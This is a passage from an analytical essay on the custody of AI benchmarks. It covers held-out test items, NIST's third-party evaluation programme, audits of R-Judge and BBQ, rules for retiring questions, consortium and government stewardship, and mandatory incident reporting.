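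### Secret questions in someone else's hands

Held-out items address contamination, a serious problem for public tests. Wohnig and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 supplied hidden answers from MMLU 57% of the time, far more often than chance. But if the curator is the one holding the secret items, everyone else depends on the curator even more.

Having a third party hold the questions reduces this problem. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, describes its programme for doing this in *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. Outside groups supply data, developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests in a closed environment and publishes the results. A developer can't mark its own answers, or withdraw the questions if it dislikes its score.

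The programme was due to begin testing in summer 2026, with tasks on quantum dots, genomics and events in videos. None of these tests AI safety, and participation is voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad result can decline to take part. The programme is a working example of a public body holding test data, but it is too new and too narrow to show that the arrangement would work for tests of dangerous abilities. It also costs more than a public test, because NIST has to provide the computers, protect both the data and the models, and run every evaluation.

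### Outside audits

An audit can find faults in a scoring rule that keeping the test questions secret would not fix. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined R-Judge, a test of whether models can tell safe records of an agent's actions from unsafe ones. R-Judge uses the F1 score, which gives no credit for correctly recognising a safe record. A program that called every record unsafe would score 0.69. Five of the 21 models in the audit scored lower than that, even though they did distinguish between records.

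The program labels every record unsafe, so it finds all the unsafe ones, and the share of its warnings that are right equals p, the share of records that are unsafe. Its F1 score is therefore 2p/(1 + p), and a score of 0.69 implies that about 53% of the records are unsafe. Anyone with the models' answers can correct the problem without help from R-Judge's curators by also reporting how many safe records each model recognised as safe.

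Auditors make mistakes too. With seven models, the same team saw signs of a trade-off: models that were better at recognising safe records in R-Judge did worse on AgentHarm (a rank correlation of −0.64). With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. If the team had published results from only seven models, other researchers might have looked for the cause of a pattern that did not exist.

Desai and colleagues found that models' accuracy on BBQ tracked their scores on reasoning tests more closely than their scores on other tests of bias. This fault has wider consequences because BBQ is often the only bias test that developers report. Its questions give too little information to answer. For example, a model is told only that John and Maria go to the gym together, then asked which of them is strong. A model that picks John may be prejudiced or may just be bad at reasoning.

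Their audit took about 1,050 hours of processing on high-end chips, a modest expense for a company but a large one for many academics. The team published the models' answers, so the maker of a new benchmark can repeat the comparison more cheaply. So far this work has mostly provided transparency, and it will correct the record only if developers stop presenting BBQ accuracy as sufficient evidence that a model is unbiased.

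### Agreed rules for retirement

A curator may keep a worn-out test in use because it still attracts citations, or abandon a useful one without notice. A rule agreed in advance would limit both. Wohnig and colleagues propose a design called PeerBench, in which the organisers would replace a fixed share of the questions every round and could publish the old ones for inspection. Before each test, they would also publish a digital fingerprint of the questions and answers, which would no longer match if anyone changed the answers afterwards.

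PeerBench exists only as a prototype. LiveBench, a language-model benchmark, comes closer to a working example because its team replaces questions monthly and releases them after use. But the team could stop or change the schedule at any time, so users still depend on its goodwill.

Regular replacement is also expensive. Replacing 10% of a 500-question benchmark each month would require 600 new questions a year, more than the original contained. A slower schedule is more realistic for safety tests that rely on clinicians or weapons experts.

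### Shared and public custody

Under shared custody, several organisations decide together what happens to a collection. This protects users against the loss of any one curator, as when Meta closed Papers With Code. The best-known example in AI is MLCommons, an industry consortium whose members include chip makers, AI developers and universities. Members write the rules for its benchmarks in working groups. It has kept MLPerf, a set of tests of how fast computers run AI, going for years, although companies compete fiercely over the results.

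Under shared custody, a group has to agree to a benchmark's rules, rather than a single curator. This offers some protection, because a company that wants a rule to favour its own product has to persuade its rivals. But the rivals have less reason to object to a rule that makes all of them look good. If every member's model fails a new safety test, for example, they may all prefer an easier one. MLPerf's success is therefore only weak evidence that shared custody would work for safety benchmarks, because a slow chip embarrasses one company, while a dangerous type of model could embarrass the whole industry.

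Governments can act without the developers' agreement, but so far they have mostly written guidance on how to test. In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) released a draft, NIST AI 800-2, which it introduced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft covers choosing benchmarks that fit a stated purpose, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. It is voluntary guidance for developers, outside evaluators and organisations that use AI.

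NIST's draft suggests considering publishing results for each question as well as the total, and it describes releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice. Both practices would make audits like the one of R-Judge much easier. The draft covers the evaluation work itself, while AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, covers the conditions under which they work. Neither document gives an outsider the power to change a published score.

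CAISI took comments until 31 March but said it did not plan to publish them. A group at Princeton University released its own, *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which argues that the draft concentrates too much on what models can do and too little on how reliably they do it. Suppose two agents each complete 70% of their tasks. One always succeeds on the same 70%, while the other has a 70% chance on every task. Over five attempts at each task, the first succeeds every time on 70% of the tasks and the second on only about 17% (0.7⁵). An average score doesn't show this difference, which matters because a company could safely give the first agent the tasks it always completes.

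The Princeton group tested 14 leading models and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. It also found grading errors in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. When the researchers used only tasks with verified answers, almost all the agents appeared better at predicting their own success, because the grading errors had made justified confidence look like overconfidence.

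### Slow committees and interested governments

The most common objection to public custody is that committees are slow. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together institutes from nine countries and the European Union. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network began in November 2024 and finished its first guidance document 20 months later, in July 2026. If the time horizon of AI agents doubles every four months, as on METR's earlier chart, it grows 32-fold in that time.

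*Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) is also narrow. It deals mainly with existing automatic tests of ability. It leaves out how to build a test, how to interpret the results, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and how likely a model is to misbehave. Most of it also leaves out agents. A safety researcher would want help with nearly all of these topics. Ten governments can probably agree on the basics of automatic testing more easily than on what counts as misbehaviour.

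A slow committee would be poorly suited to writing tests for abilities that appeared last month. It could still be good at managing archives, secret test questions and retirement rules, because users benefit when nobody can change those decisions overnight. If a slow committee had controlled Perspective, researchers would at least have had some warning before its scores changed.

Governments can work faster with a private partner, but they may inherit the partner's conflicts of interest. In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark to help agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry, through a partnership with NIST's centre, by then renamed CAISSI (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). There is no evidence that Meta's stake in Scale affected DualChem, but those behind a government-backed benchmark may still have an interest in its results.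 The centre has also continued to write guidance, and in November it asked for comments on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), about measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks.

The second objection is that governments have interests of their own, as the American case shows. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a presentation from March, includes a task to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the agency's framework for managing AI risks. A public curator under similar instructions could drop a misinformation benchmark for political reasons, even if the test was good. A government is also not necessarily more open than a small nonprofit. Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House finalised a voluntary framework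 for testing advanced models in August 2026 without releasing the document or the measures it would use.

These are good reasons not to give one government sole custody of anything important. Joint custody by several governments would make political interference harder but slow decisions further. It may be more practical for public bodies to keep copies of collections and secret test items while small groups continue to write new tests. If either failed or came under pressure, researchers would still have the other.

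Governments, unlike nonprofits and consortia, can make companies report harm. Mandatory reports could supply the independent list of incidents that capture-recapture needs, but current laws are far from providing it, as Mengesha and colleagues describe. The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems and the most powerful general-purpose models, but different authorities receive them and none has to combine or publish them. California's law covers only a handful of developers and the gravest events, and it does not require public disclosure either. Until some of these reports become public, researchers will have to keep estimating the number of AI harms from the news.
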